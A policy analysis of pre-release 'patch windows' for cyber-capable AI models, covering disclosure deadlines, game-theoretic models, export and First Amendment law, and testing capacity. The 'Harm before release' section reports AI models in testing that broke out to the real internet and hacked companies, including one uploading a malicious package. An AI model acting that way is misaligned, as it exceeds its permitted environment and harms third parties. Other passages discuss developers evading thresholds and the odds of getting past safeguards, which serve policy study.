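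In 2008 Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu published a model of coordinated disclosure in which a coordinator decides when to publish a flaw and the software's maker decides when to patch it. If the coordinator publishes at once, attackers learn of the flaw before anyone has a patch, but if it never publishes, the maker has little reason to hurry, since patching costs it money and its customers bear much of the damage from an attack. The best deadline is long enough for the maker to write a patch but short enough to keep it from delaying. Ninety days, sometimes with 30 more, became the industry's norm.

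*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) says this arrangement depends on three conditions. Attackers must not already know about the flaw. The maker must be able to patch it before somebody else finds it. Once the patch is out, most users must be able to install it before attackers can turn it into an exploit.

The second condition used to be fairly safe to assume. *SoK*, a 2026 survey by Lbath, Suri and colleagues of AI's record in finding and fixing flaws, cites an older estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7 percent of privately held zero-days each year. At that rate, the chance that anyone else finds a particular flaw during a 90-day embargo is about 1.4 percent.

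AI makes all three conditions harder to meet. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, within six weeks of one another, and attackers tried to exploit it before the embargo ended. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found an exploit when the developer had only a rough idea of the flaw. An embargo may therefore no longer protect anyone once a rumour of the flaw gets out, even if the details stay secret.

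It is harder to show that attackers in general have become faster. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) replots data on 3,549 exploited flaws, in which the median time from disclosure to first exploit fell from 771 days for flaws disclosed in 2018 to zero for those disclosed in 2025 and 2026. The exact zero is partly a rounding effect, according to the paper. A bigger problem is that a flaw disclosed in 2026 hasn't been public for 771 days, so any slow exploits are still missing from the data and the recent medians will look short whatever attackers do.

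Lbath and colleagues avoid most of this problem by counting only flaws that CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of their publication. The median for those flaws was between two and five days in every year from 2022 to 2026, with no trend. They also cite the security firm Mandiant, which found that the average time from patch to first attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. Attackers were already fast before cyber-capable models arrived, and the public record doesn't yet show that the models have sped them up.

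Google and Anthropic are shortening their disclosure deadlines without waiting for better data. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days in widely used software, used to allow 90 days for a patch and 30 more for users to install it. In November, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team would now publish every flaw after 90 days, then after 60 from February 2027, and after 30 from January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. Both organizations give the growing chance of rediscovery as a reason.

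A 30-day disclosure deadline doesn't show that 30 days is enough for a patch window. The deadline exposes one flaw that the software's maker already knows about, while a general release exposes every flaw the model can find, including those nobody has reported. Flaws are also rediscovered quickly now partly because capable models are on general release, which is what a patch window postpones.

### A race over unequal distances

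Landolt and colleagues treat the release of a model as a game with three players: a developer, a defender and an attacker. The developer moves first and chooses a window, the number of weeks when only the defender has the new model. With a window of zero, both sides get the model at once. The developer can also choose an embargo, so that neither side gets it. The defender and the attacker then race for 48 weeks, making one move a week.

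The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, and even then users install it gradually, a ninth of them each week. That pace comes from the security firm Edgescan's estimate that the software sector takes 63 days on average to repair a flaw. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then attack every week, doing less damage as more users install the patch. Once the defender ships a patch, the attacker can also save time by working backwards from it to an exploit.

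Each step has a fixed weekly chance of success, which depends on the player's model. With Mythos Preview, a player has a 31 percent chance each week of finding the flaw. The attacker then has a 26 percent chance of writing an exploit, and the defender has a 31 percent chance of writing a patch and a 37 percent chance of finishing the tests. With Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, those four chances are 22, 14, 24 and 29 percent. A step with a 25 percent weekly chance takes four weeks on average, so adding up the average waits for each side's steps gives an estimate of how long that side needs.

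If both sides have Opus 4.6, the attacker has an exploit after an average of 11.7 weeks and the defender ships a patch after 13.2. If both sides get Mythos Preview, those times fall to 7.1 and 10.2 weeks, and the attacker's lead grows from a week and a half to about three weeks. If only the defender gets Mythos Preview, the patch ships after 10.2 weeks, a week and a half before the attacker has an exploit. These figures leave out the shortcut and the slow installation of patches, but they show why Landolt and colleagues conclude that defenders benefit from having a better model than attackers and gain little when both sides improve together.

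The full game includes the parts that the sums leave out. The researchers solve it by finding the best moves in the last week, then working back week by week to the start. One unit of loss is the damage done in a week by an exploit that nobody has patched. When both sides have Mythos Preview, the defender loses 13.2 units over the 48 weeks. When the attacker has only Opus 4.6, the loss falls to 9.5 units.

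The best window comes from repeating the calculation for every possible length and subtracting a cost for each week the developer holds the model back. For Mythos Preview, the best window is 12 weeks with one flaw to repair and 24 weeks (168 days) with two.

Anthropic's window in the spring was shorter, at nine weeks, but the comparison isn't exact because some partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the April announcement, and the public version released in June had safeguards against hacking.

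The researchers also tested whether the result holds given uncertainty about the models' abilities. They looked at four successive upgrades, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, and for each drew 150 random sets of abilities around their estimates. Giving defenders early access was the best choice in 80 to 95 percent of the draws, depending on the upgrade. The length of that early access varied much more. For Mythos Preview and a single flaw, the middle 80 percent of draws gave windows of 9 to 15 weeks. For the upgrade from GPT-4o to OpenAI's o4-mini, the corresponding range was 8 to 36 weeks.

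The figure of 80 to 95 percent is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it rests on an AI model's estimates of what each model can do in a week, not on timed tests of real defenders with Mythos Preview against real attackers without it. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played a panel of five "experts", including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and converted benchmark results into weekly probabilities. The random draws reflect how far the five roles disagreed, so if GPT-5.1 made the same mistake in every role, the mistake would not widen the range.

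The cost of delay is also a guess, because developers don't publish what a week's wait costs them. Landolt and colleagues tried a range of costs and chose one at which the best window is neither zero nor the maximum. Early access for defenders remained the best choice for Mythos Preview across the costs they examined, but a higher cost shortens the window. A government would presumably count the cost differently, and the paper notes that a developer weighing its own losses may choose a shorter window than society would want.

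The researchers also modeled no more than three flaws, because the game becomes too large to solve with more than a few, whereas Mythos Preview found thousands. Adding a second flaw doubled the best window, but it would be wrong to keep doubling for each further flaw, because each player in the game can make only one move a week, while Microsoft can have many teams working on many flaws. The 63-day repair time is an average for the software sector, so it is a poor guide to repair times in hospitals. The researchers say their model identifies a good strategy, not a precise duration.

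For a lawmaker, the most important possibility this game omits is that the attacker gets access before the window closes, because a partner leaks the new model or a rival releases an equivalent.

### The chance that defenders finish in time

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) starts from this omission. Commey assumes that attackers may get a substitute at any time by stealing the AI model, building their own or downloading someone else's. A patch window therefore gives defenders an exclusive head start only if they deploy their protection before attackers get a substitute and before the developer releases the model to the public.

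The chance of this depends on three numbers. The defenders' deployment rate, μ, is how many times a year they would finish on average if they kept starting again, so μ = 2.5 means that deployment takes 1/2.5 of a year, or 146 days, on average. The attackers' substitution rate, λ, works the same way. The length of the window in years is τ. If both events are equally likely on any given day until they occur, the chance that the defenders finish in time is

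μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ)).

The first part is the chance that defenders beat attackers when there is no release date. If defenders are three times as fast as attackers, they win three races in four. The second part is the chance that either side has finished before the window closes. Lengthening the window raises only the second part, which cannot exceed one, so the first part is the limit on what waiting can achieve.

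Commey's illustrative baseline is μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95, which means attackers take a little over a year on average to find a substitute. In a second example in the paper, defenders need two years (μ = 0.5) and attackers three months (λ = 4). The table gives the formula's results for both examples and for an intermediate case, in which defenders keep their baseline speed but attackers need only four months (λ = 3).

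| Length of window | Baseline: defenders 146 days, attackers about 1 year | Defenders 146 days, attackers 4 months | Defenders 2 years, attackers 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 9% | 9% | 2% |
| 30 days | 18% | 17% | 3% |
| 90 days | 42% | 34% | 7% |
| 168 days | 58% | 42% | 10% |
| 1 year | 70% | 45% | 11% |
| No limit | 72% | 45% | 11% |

At the baseline, the 14 days that some companies reportedly wanted in May would give defenders about a 9 percent chance of success. Ninety days would give them 42 percent, and the 168 days from the other model would give them 58 percent. A full year would raise the chance to 70 percent, and an unlimited wait would raise it only to 72 percent. In the worst column, Commey describes the year-long window as "nearly empty" because it would seem generous but fail eight times in nine.

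For the shortest windows, the speed of defenders matters much more than the speed of attackers. With 30 days, defenders have an 18 percent chance of finishing first if attackers take a year and 17 percent if they take four months, because the window usually closes before either side has finished. Doubling defenders' speed would raise the baseline chance at 30 days from 18 to about 33 percent, slightly more than doubling the window would. It would also raise the highest chance that any window could give, from 72 to 84 percent. A government might therefore get more from paying for patching staff than from a longer delay.

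The formula probably overstates the chance that a short window will succeed. It assumes that deployment is as likely to finish on the second day as on the hundredth, but nobody writes, tests and installs a patch across a hospital group in two days. If the work always takes at least three weeks, a 14-day window has no chance of success, rather than the 9 percent the formula gives. The formula also describes one typical deployment and doesn't account for faulty patches or leaks from the trusted partners.

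This measure of success leaves out some of a window's benefits and harms. A window that fails against a state intelligence agency may still keep the model away from petty criminals, who are less able to find substitutes. Commey therefore builds a broader welfare model that weighs the benefits of access against the harm from both kinds of attacker and the drawback of releasing weights that nobody can recall. It compares four policies: keeping the AI model under controlled access, giving selected defenders a window before publishing the weights, publishing the weights at once with safeguards that a skilled user can remove, and publishing them with minimal restrictions.

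The defender-first window is narrowly the best option at the baseline, with a best length of 1.72 years. Commey cautions against reading that as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum the model allowed. In part of the range where attackers find substitutes quickly, the best window is either a few days or nearly two years, and both are almost exactly as good as immediate release with safeguards. The model is therefore little help to a legislature choosing a specific length.

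Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen uncertain inputs. Immediate release with safeguards came out best in 43.6 percent of them, the defender-first window in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent and minimal restrictions in 6.8 percent. These figures are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities that each policy is right, and they change with the ranges chosen for the inputs. Controlled access came out best in only 7.7 percent of combinations when the ranges were narrower, and in 32.3 percent when they were wider, almost level with safeguarded release at 33.4 percent.

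The combinations that fit cyber-capable models matter more than the totals across all combinations. Controlled access was the best policy in 2.5 percent of combinations when misuse by ordinary attackers was at its mildest, and in 38.2 percent when it was at its worst. Someone who expects a model like Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, to set off a wave of ransomware should use the second figure and give little weight to immediate release's overall lead. All the policies except controlled access also end with downloadable weights, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI released their cyber-capable models as hosted services.

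### How fast defenders moved in 2026

Neither paper measured μ, but there is now some evidence about it. Commey's baseline implies that half of defenders would finish within about 101 days. That is close to the Moody's medians of 87 and 107 days, but the Moody's figures cover only the time an organisation takes to install a patch that already exists. A patch window would also have to leave time for someone to find the flaw and for the maker to fix it.

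Software makers take a long time to fix reported flaws, and that time has hardly changed. Lbath and colleagues examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to software makers and gives them 120 days to respond. The annual median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days from 2016 to 2026. If making and installing a patch together take 200 days on average, which may be optimistic given these figures, the baseline chance for a 90-day window drops from 42 to about 33 percent.

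The best makers do much better than this. Google's Chrome team fixed outside reports in a median of 36 to 45 days during 2026, and in 16 to 26 days when the report named an AI system as the finder. How a report arrives also seems to matter. Outside maintainers fixed 5 to 26 percent of the reports that finders sent in bulk, but 58 to 94 percent of those from programmes that selected their reports carefully or worked inside the maker's own process. The programmes differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that sending fewer, better reports would speed up repairs. But it suggests that how much gets fixed in a window of a given length could depend heavily on how the partners use it.

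Project Glasswing offers the nearest thing to a direct test. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 large American organisations that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. After the launch, the organisations with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the Chinese firms. They took no longer than before to fix the flaws that people reported to them, although the new findings could easily have slowed their other work.

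The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month also fell by about two thirds, from 1.4 percent. This was not a large drop in attacks. In a separate comparison with large firms outside China, Mosk found no change in the number of exploited flaws. If a company discloses twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number as before, the share halves. The finding shows that the extra disclosures didn't give attackers a set of new targets, which was a reasonable fear, but not that Glasswing prevented attacks.

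Companies outside the programme may have gained a little too. After the launch, independent researchers who had worked only on the partners' software moved to software that Mythos Preview hadn't searched. They reported 57 percent fewer flaws in the partners' software and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code.

All of this concerns software makers. The data show when a company published a fix but not, as Mosk points out, whether any user installed it. The partners, which Anthropic chose, were also among the best-equipped technology companies in the world. For companies like these, a window of about 90 days looks long enough to be worth having, but the hospitals that run their software can't start installing a fix until it comes out.

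### A fixed date or evidence of deployment?

Because time can pass without systems being repaired, Commey argues that a defender-first window should end when defenders reach concrete milestones, such as tested patches, protected systems, repaired open-source components, and help for organisations that couldn't have deployed a fix on their own. This is close to a readiness condition, although Commey is advising release reviewers and doesn't propose a law. Commey writes that without records of who deployed what and when, nobody can distinguish a real head start from "privileged access that never became protection".

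But milestones can take a very long time to reach. Suppose a law holds Heron back until nine in ten organisations have deployed the fixes, and they deploy at Commey's baseline speed. Half would have deployed them after 101 days, but the law would hold Heron for 336 days. By then there would be a 58 percent chance that attackers had a substitute. In Commey's main set of tests, the deployment rate varies between one and four a year, which would put the same milestone anywhere from 210 to 840 days away. Officials couldn't tell a developer how long to expect to wait, so the developer couldn't plan for the release.

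Project Zero has moved in the opposite direction from Commey's advice, and its deadline no longer depends on repairs. Its old policy depended partly on whether a maker had fixed a flaw, and the two sides often exchanged several messages before agreeing on whether it had. Some companies now respond by temporarily switching off the affected code instead of patching it, which makes "fixed" harder to define. The team also used to find a few flaws a year in some products and now finds several a week. Silvanovich writes that decisions needing the maker's agreement were "quickly becoming unmanageable". The team will still track repairs and say publicly when a flaw remains open.

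If one of the most skilled security teams in the world finds it too laborious to agree with software makers on what counts as fixed, an official would struggle to do it for thousands of hospitals. A mistake would also have greater consequences, since it could keep a product worth billions off the market or let it out too early. An official could sample organisations and wouldn't have to settle every flaw, but even a sample would require a definition of "fixed" that could withstand a legal challenge from a developer.

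A fixed deadline can backfire. When Project Zero consulted the companies that receive most of its reports, they warned that some software makers might give up on a deadline they couldn't meet. Others might rush to fix the flaws that had a deadline while more serious ones waited. Project Zero responded by shortening its deadline in stages over 14 months. A government could likewise start with a long window for the first models and shorten it as repair gets faster.

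The two approaches can also be combined, much as they are in Anthropic's new disclosure policy. The policy sets fixed default deadlines but lets the company negotiate a longer period for software that is hard to update, such as that in critical infrastructure. It shortens the deadline to seven days for flaws that attackers are already using. A release law might hold Heron for 90 days by default, allow one extension if officials find that patches for specified systems are unfinished, and let the window end early if attackers clearly have an equivalent model.

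The early ending matters because once attackers have a substitute, holding Heron back no longer denies them the capability, but it still denies Heron to every defender who isn't a trusted partner. Commey recommends reopening a release decision when new foreign weights appear, when running a model becomes much cheaper, or when defenders fail to deploy what they promised. In that last case, officials could reasonably extend the window because the protection isn't there, or end it because more time evidently won't produce any.

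No single window length would suit everyone it is meant to protect. In about 90 days, a good software maker could find and fix many flaws. Getting those fixes into nine in ten hospitals might take most of a year or longer, and by then defenders may have lost their head start. A 90-day window would mainly help the companies that write software, so a legislature that chooses it should have another plan for the organisations that run the software.

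### Does a buffer only buy time?

Lee doubts that a patch window of any length would make a release safe, because too much code is exposed and too little of it has been tested. Lee compares the window to a hurricane warning, which gives people time to board up their windows but doesn't stop the storm. The danger is that politicians will treat announcing a patch window as the solution and nobody will use the time.

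A queueing model supports the worry. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models an organisation's repairs as a queue and examines whether new flaws arrive faster than staff can deal with them. Suppose Heron finds 60 serious flaws a week in a company's products and its engineers can repair 40. After 90 days the company has repaired about 510 flaws and has a backlog of about 260 that are known but still open. After 168 days it has repaired 960, but the backlog has grown to 480. A longer window would help this company only if Heron started to run out of flaws to find or the company hired more engineers.

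Lee also argues that scanning and patching the world's code once won't be enough, because the next model will find flaws that this one missed. Closing off source code won't prevent that, since a capable model can find flaws by probing how a finished product behaves. Anthropic released three versions of its Opus model in the 112 days between 5 February and 28 May 2026. If a 168-day window had applied to each, the first would have reached the public in late July, when partners would already have had both successors.

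These overlapping windows would burden developers, but they would answer part of Lee's objection. If every model reached the public 168 days late, trusted partners would always have a better model than the public, and Landolt and colleagues found that such a gap is protective. Trusted partners would get a new head start with each model, as long as attackers could not get comparable models elsewhere.

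That condition is the weak point, and partners could undermine it as well as outside substitutes. Lee notes that North Korean operatives have got jobs at Western companies as remote engineers and security staff. An adversary who wants early access to Heron could try to get a job at a partner. Adding partners lets more defenders work during the window, but it also adds people who might leak or misuse the model.

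Lee still sees value in a buffer because it gives people time to prepare and keeps them from being caught by surprise. The hurricane comparison may understate that value. Boarding up a window doesn't weaken the storm, but Heron can't exploit a flaw on an updated machine if the software maker repaired it before Heron's release. The 271 repairs in Firefox were of this kind.

Some preparation doesn't depend on patches. Even if a supplier can't fix its records program in 30 days, a hospital that uses it could spend the month testing its backups and rehearsing a day on paper records.

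## Could a government enforce the rule on its own developers?

A patch window helps only if developers can't release their models before it ends. If Congress passed a release condition, the US government could probably enforce it against a company that sells access to a hosted model, because a court can order the company to switch the service off. Without a new law, officials have only partial substitutes. A release rule also wouldn't cover what a developer does with a model before release, and in 2026 models from several companies broke into real systems during tests.

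### What existing law allows

In early May 2026, when the White House was considering a compulsory review of new models, *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) found no law that clearly let the president impose one. Ball and Frazier quickly dismissed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which presidents mostly use for sanctions on foreign countries, and the Communications Act of 1934. Using either one to review American companies' products would probably stretch it further than courts would accept.

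Ball and Frazier took the Defense Production Act more seriously, because President Biden had relied on it in a 2023 order that required testing of AI models. President Trump rescinded the order in 2025. Congress passed the act in 1950 so that the government could get the goods it needed in an emergency. Title I lets the president make companies accept defence contracts and fill them first. Title III offers loan guarantees and grants for producing critical materials. Title VII lets officials collect information from companies, which is closer to what a review needs, but officials normally use it to find weak points in supply chains. Ball and Frazier doubt that it lets officials demand an unreleased model. Even if it did, officials could only inspect Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, and could not use Title VII to hold back its release.

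Their shortlist left out export-control law, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic five weeks later. According to Just Security, the June directive was most likely based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets Commerce send an is-informed letter about activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. A model that finds flaws in hospital software is dangerous, but it is hard to argue that it is part of such a weapons programme.

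Export law is also poorly suited to this purpose because it restricts access only by foreigners. A developer that could check every user's citizenship could have kept selling Fable 5 to Americans, including criminals. The June directive took the model away from everyone only because Anthropic had no such check.

Export law is even weaker against downloadable weights, because it generally exempts software that its maker has already published for anyone to use. Sherman (2026) notes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that controls on software and data have fared far worse than controls on physical goods. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

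The government is also a large customer. It could refuse to buy from a developer that releases models early, or write a patch window into its contracts, but this would bind only companies that want its business. The Pentagon already used this kind of pressure in a different dispute in early 2026, when it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

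Courts have disagreed about whether that was lawful. In August a federal judge in California found that the label was retaliation for the company's public criticism, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. In September a divided appeals court in Washington ruled that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Claude from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Officials seem to have a lot of freedom over what they buy, but they risk losing in court if they appear to be punishing a critic. Neither ruling concerns what Anthropic may sell to anyone else.

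Ball and Frazier proposed instead that developers voluntarily let CAISI test a new model for two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI found a serious threat, it would tell CISA, whose director could then decide that a significant cyber incident was "likely to occur imminently". That decision would unlock money from the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund for public and private organisations to check and protect their networks.

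Few release proposals link testing a model to helping the organisations it endangers, so this is a useful idea. But the fund is small. In 2021, Congress gave it $100 million over five years. If CISA spent all of that on the country's 6,000 hospitals and 50,000 water systems, each would get less than $1,800. Under a voluntary scheme, the developer also wouldn't have to wait for the help to arrive.

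### Challenges in court

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued over the June directive. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* that the company builds its platform on Anthropic's models and employs Canadian developers, who lost access along with everyone else. In its complaint, the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order.

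Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never rule on whether they were lawful. Legion also could not use the statute under which people ordinarily challenge an agency's decision as arbitrary, because Congress exempted decisions under the export-control act from it. A challenger can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave them, but those claims are harder to win.

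Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued four federal offices on 1 September to make them disclose the August framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind it. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, writes that the administration had not disclosed any legal basis. A voluntary framework may not need one, but if officials tried to enforce it, a developer's lawyers would first ask for its legal basis.

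Other plaintiffs want courts to go further than the government has. In November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to freeze AI development, citing cyberattacks and catastrophic risks (Nagle, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*). A freeze would go well beyond a delayed release or anything the bills in Congress would routinely require.

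A law passed by Congress would settle most doubts about authority, but developers could still challenge it under the First Amendment. The outcome would depend largely on whether courts see a model as speech or as a machine. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) argues for treating models as speech because Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and because developers exercise editorial control when they choose training data and shape a model's guardrails. An article in Lawfare argues that language models have a claim to be "pure speech". If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a rule is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest.

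*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) takes the other side, arguing that people use source code to explain ideas to one another, while weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* makes a similar point about outputs. A chatbot can say Paul is its favorite Beatle even if nobody at the company agrees, so it is hard to say which human is speaking. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a paper on the litigation risks of licensing models, predicts that the First Amendment will protect a model's algorithms but probably not its weights.

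The closest precedent is inconclusive. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that export licensing of encryption source code was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing.

The case for protecting an exploit that shuts down a hospital is weak. But a release condition holds back all of Heron, including its essays and tax advice, to block the exploits. A partial release that restricted only the hacking functions would be easier to defend as narrowly drawn.

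In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but would still build First Amendment protections into any licensing system. The Supreme Court described some protections of this kind in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. It held that a censor must act quickly, go to court to keep a film off the screen, and carry the burden of proof there. Congress could adapt a test of AI models to those terms by adding a short deadline and prompt court review.

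A readiness condition would be the hardest to adapt, because it would hold back one company's model until other organisations repaired their computers, which could take years. If courts treated models as speech, the condition would almost certainly need an end date.

Due process is a smaller obstacle. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* finds limited due process concerns about a licensing scheme, and a statute can provide notice, written reasons and an appeal. A private letter that takes effect the evening it arrives, as one did in June, is much more open to a due process challenge.

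### What would count as release?

A law also has to say which event needs permission, because a developer can release a model in stages. Suppose Heron's developer lets its own staff use the model from 1 January, gives it to trusted partners on 1 March, and opens a paid preview to 3,000 companies on 1 April. It then offers Heron to anyone with an account on 30 May and publishes the weights in September. The table shows how each kind of rule would apply at each stage if the law covers only general release and sets a waiting period of 90 days.

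| Step | Who can use Heron | Model test | Waiting period | Readiness condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use, 1 January | Developer's staff and AI agents | No effect | Clock has not started | No effect |
| Partner access, 1 March | About 50 organisations repairing software | Testers can begin work | Clock starts | Officials start tracking repairs |
| Paid preview, 1 April | 3,000 paying companies | No effect unless the law counts previews | No effect unless the law counts previews | No effect unless the law counts previews |
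| Hosted service, 30 May | Anyone with an account | Heron must pass with its safeguards on | 90 days have passed | Officials must have certified the sectors |
| Downloadable weights, September | Anyone, permanently | Heron should pass with no safeguards | Old clock has run out | Sectors must withstand Heron without safeguards |

The paid preview is the most likely loophole. Google called Gmail a beta version from 2004 to 2009, by which time it had tens of millions of users. If a preview doesn't count as a release, Heron's developer could add customers for years without officially launching the model. If all outside access counts, as it probably would have under Romney's bill, the rule also keeps Heron from defenders. A better rule would depend on why an organisation is given access. The law could exempt organisations that receive Heron to find and repair flaws, cap their number, and count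 access by any other customer as a release.

Downloadable weights need separate permission. A hosted Heron might pass its test because a classifier blocks requests for exploits, but someone who downloads the weights can run them without the classifier. The new test should therefore measure what Heron can do without safeguards. Any waiting period should also restart, because by September the public will have had three months with only the safeguarded model, and the version without safeguards would still be new to most attackers.

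### Getting round a threshold

Most rules would apply only to models above some threshold, which gives developers a reason to stay just below it. The threshold of 10^26 training operations in the two older Senate bills would be fairly easy to avoid. Instead of training one model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, a developer could train two with half as many each, one to find flaws and one to write exploits, and sell software that passes work between them. It could also keep a large Heron in-house and train a small model on its answers. The small model might need a tiny fraction of the operations and still gain much of the large model's skill. A careful law would add up the training operations used for all models sold as one product, and would include those used for any model that served as a teacher.

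A threshold based on tested ability, like the one the NSA director sets under Executive Order 14409, deals with both tricks as long as testers examine the finished product. It is more vulnerable to gradual change. Suppose the law requires a new test only when an update raises Heron's score by at least 10 percent over the previous version. Twelve monthly updates of 4 percent each would make Heron 60 percent better within a year without triggering a test. If the law instead compares each update with the last version that passed, the third update would trigger a test.

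Aviation has had the same problem. In 2017 the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX as a change to a design it had first certified in 1967. FAA reviewers understood too little about the plane's new flight-control software, which later contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

A model's name doesn't reliably show whether the model is new. Fable 5, for example, is the public version of Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). Anthropic was open about this and had a good reason to sell two versions. But another developer might get a model approved under one name and then argue that a near-copy under another name was already covered, or was too different to need the same test.

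Approval should therefore apply to a specific set of weights and safeguards together. Otherwise a developer could pass with a strict classifier and relax it when customers complained. Developers would have a reason to do this, since the classifier that got Fable 5 back on sale also refused harmless coding requests more often. But sending government testers every small change would overwhelm them. Heron's developer might instead report all changes and submit for testing only those that weaken a safeguard or add up to a large gain in skill.

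### Harm before release

In the summer of 2026, AI companies' own experiments led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) cites a report that the companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which experiments had gone wrong, though many of those may have been minor.

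Anthropic disclosed four serious cases between 30 July and 9 September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had been reckless in discounting evidence that their surroundings were real. CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) that Meta had confirmed a similar case, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

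No rule about general release would have stopped these attacks, because the models were still in development or testing. A long patch window could add to the danger if the developer spends the extra months running more experiments. Testing how well Heron attacks also requires such experiments, because it has to attack something. According to SecureWorld, developers sometimes give CAISI versions with reduced guardrails for this purpose. A law that requires testing should therefore also set rules for containing the tests.

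*The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), a Brennan Center for Justice brief, argues that safeguards must also address "risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors". The summer's incidents support this. A company whose network Heron breaks into suffers the same damage whether or not Heron is on sale. Developers also have the most capable models before anyone else does, often without the safeguards they add for customers. MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee scientifically based protocols for AI research, with legal force.

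Existing law may not fill the gap. The main federal hacking statute punishes people who intentionally enter a system without permission, and a developer whose model got out of a badly configured test could argue that the intrusion was unintended. Victims could still sue for negligence, but only after the damage was done and only if they knew whose model caused it.

Rules on internal use are harder to enforce than rules on release, because launches are public, while only a company's staff may notice when an agent gets out of a test. Officials would need access to logs, inspectors on site, or employees willing to report problems. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, says that companies' voluntary reports have proved insufficient and calls for compulsory incident reporting backed by investigations. That would be a reasonable first step, and it would interfere with research much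 less than requiring permission for each experiment.

### Who would test the models?

CAISI, the obvious agency to run model tests, had a difficult year and now has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and a budget of $10 million a year. That is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and less than the $15 million that Sexton gave. If each employee cost $250,000 in pay and overheads, the whole budget would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

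White House officials pushed out one CAISI director, Collin Burns, four days into the job because of ties to Anthropic, SecureWorld reports. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has been filling in. The centre has also lost staff and stopped publishing its research. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, told Politico that there had been "no hiring of experts" for this kind of work, according to PYMNTS.

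CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. The government founded it in 2023, so it has averaged roughly 16 a year. If five developers each released a new model every two months, CAISI would have to complete 30 a year, not counting updates.

The evidence on how long a proper evaluation takes is indirect. Ball and Frazier's two or three weeks, the 14 days that companies wanted and the 30 days in the executive order are proposals or limits, not measurements. One of the British institute's tests gives some idea of the work. It required Mythos Preview to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human about 20 hours. A model may finish faster, but testers have to repeat the attack many times, try different tools and work out why some runs failed.

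It is much easier for an evaluation to prove that a model is dangerous than to prove that it is safe. If Heron writes a working exploit, the testers know that it can. If it doesn't, they may have used the wrong prompts or stopped too soon. Suppose that each attempt to get past Heron's safeguards has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding. Testers who make 300 attempts would have a 74 percent chance of never getting through, while attackers who make 5,000 would have a better than 99 percent chance of getting through at least once.

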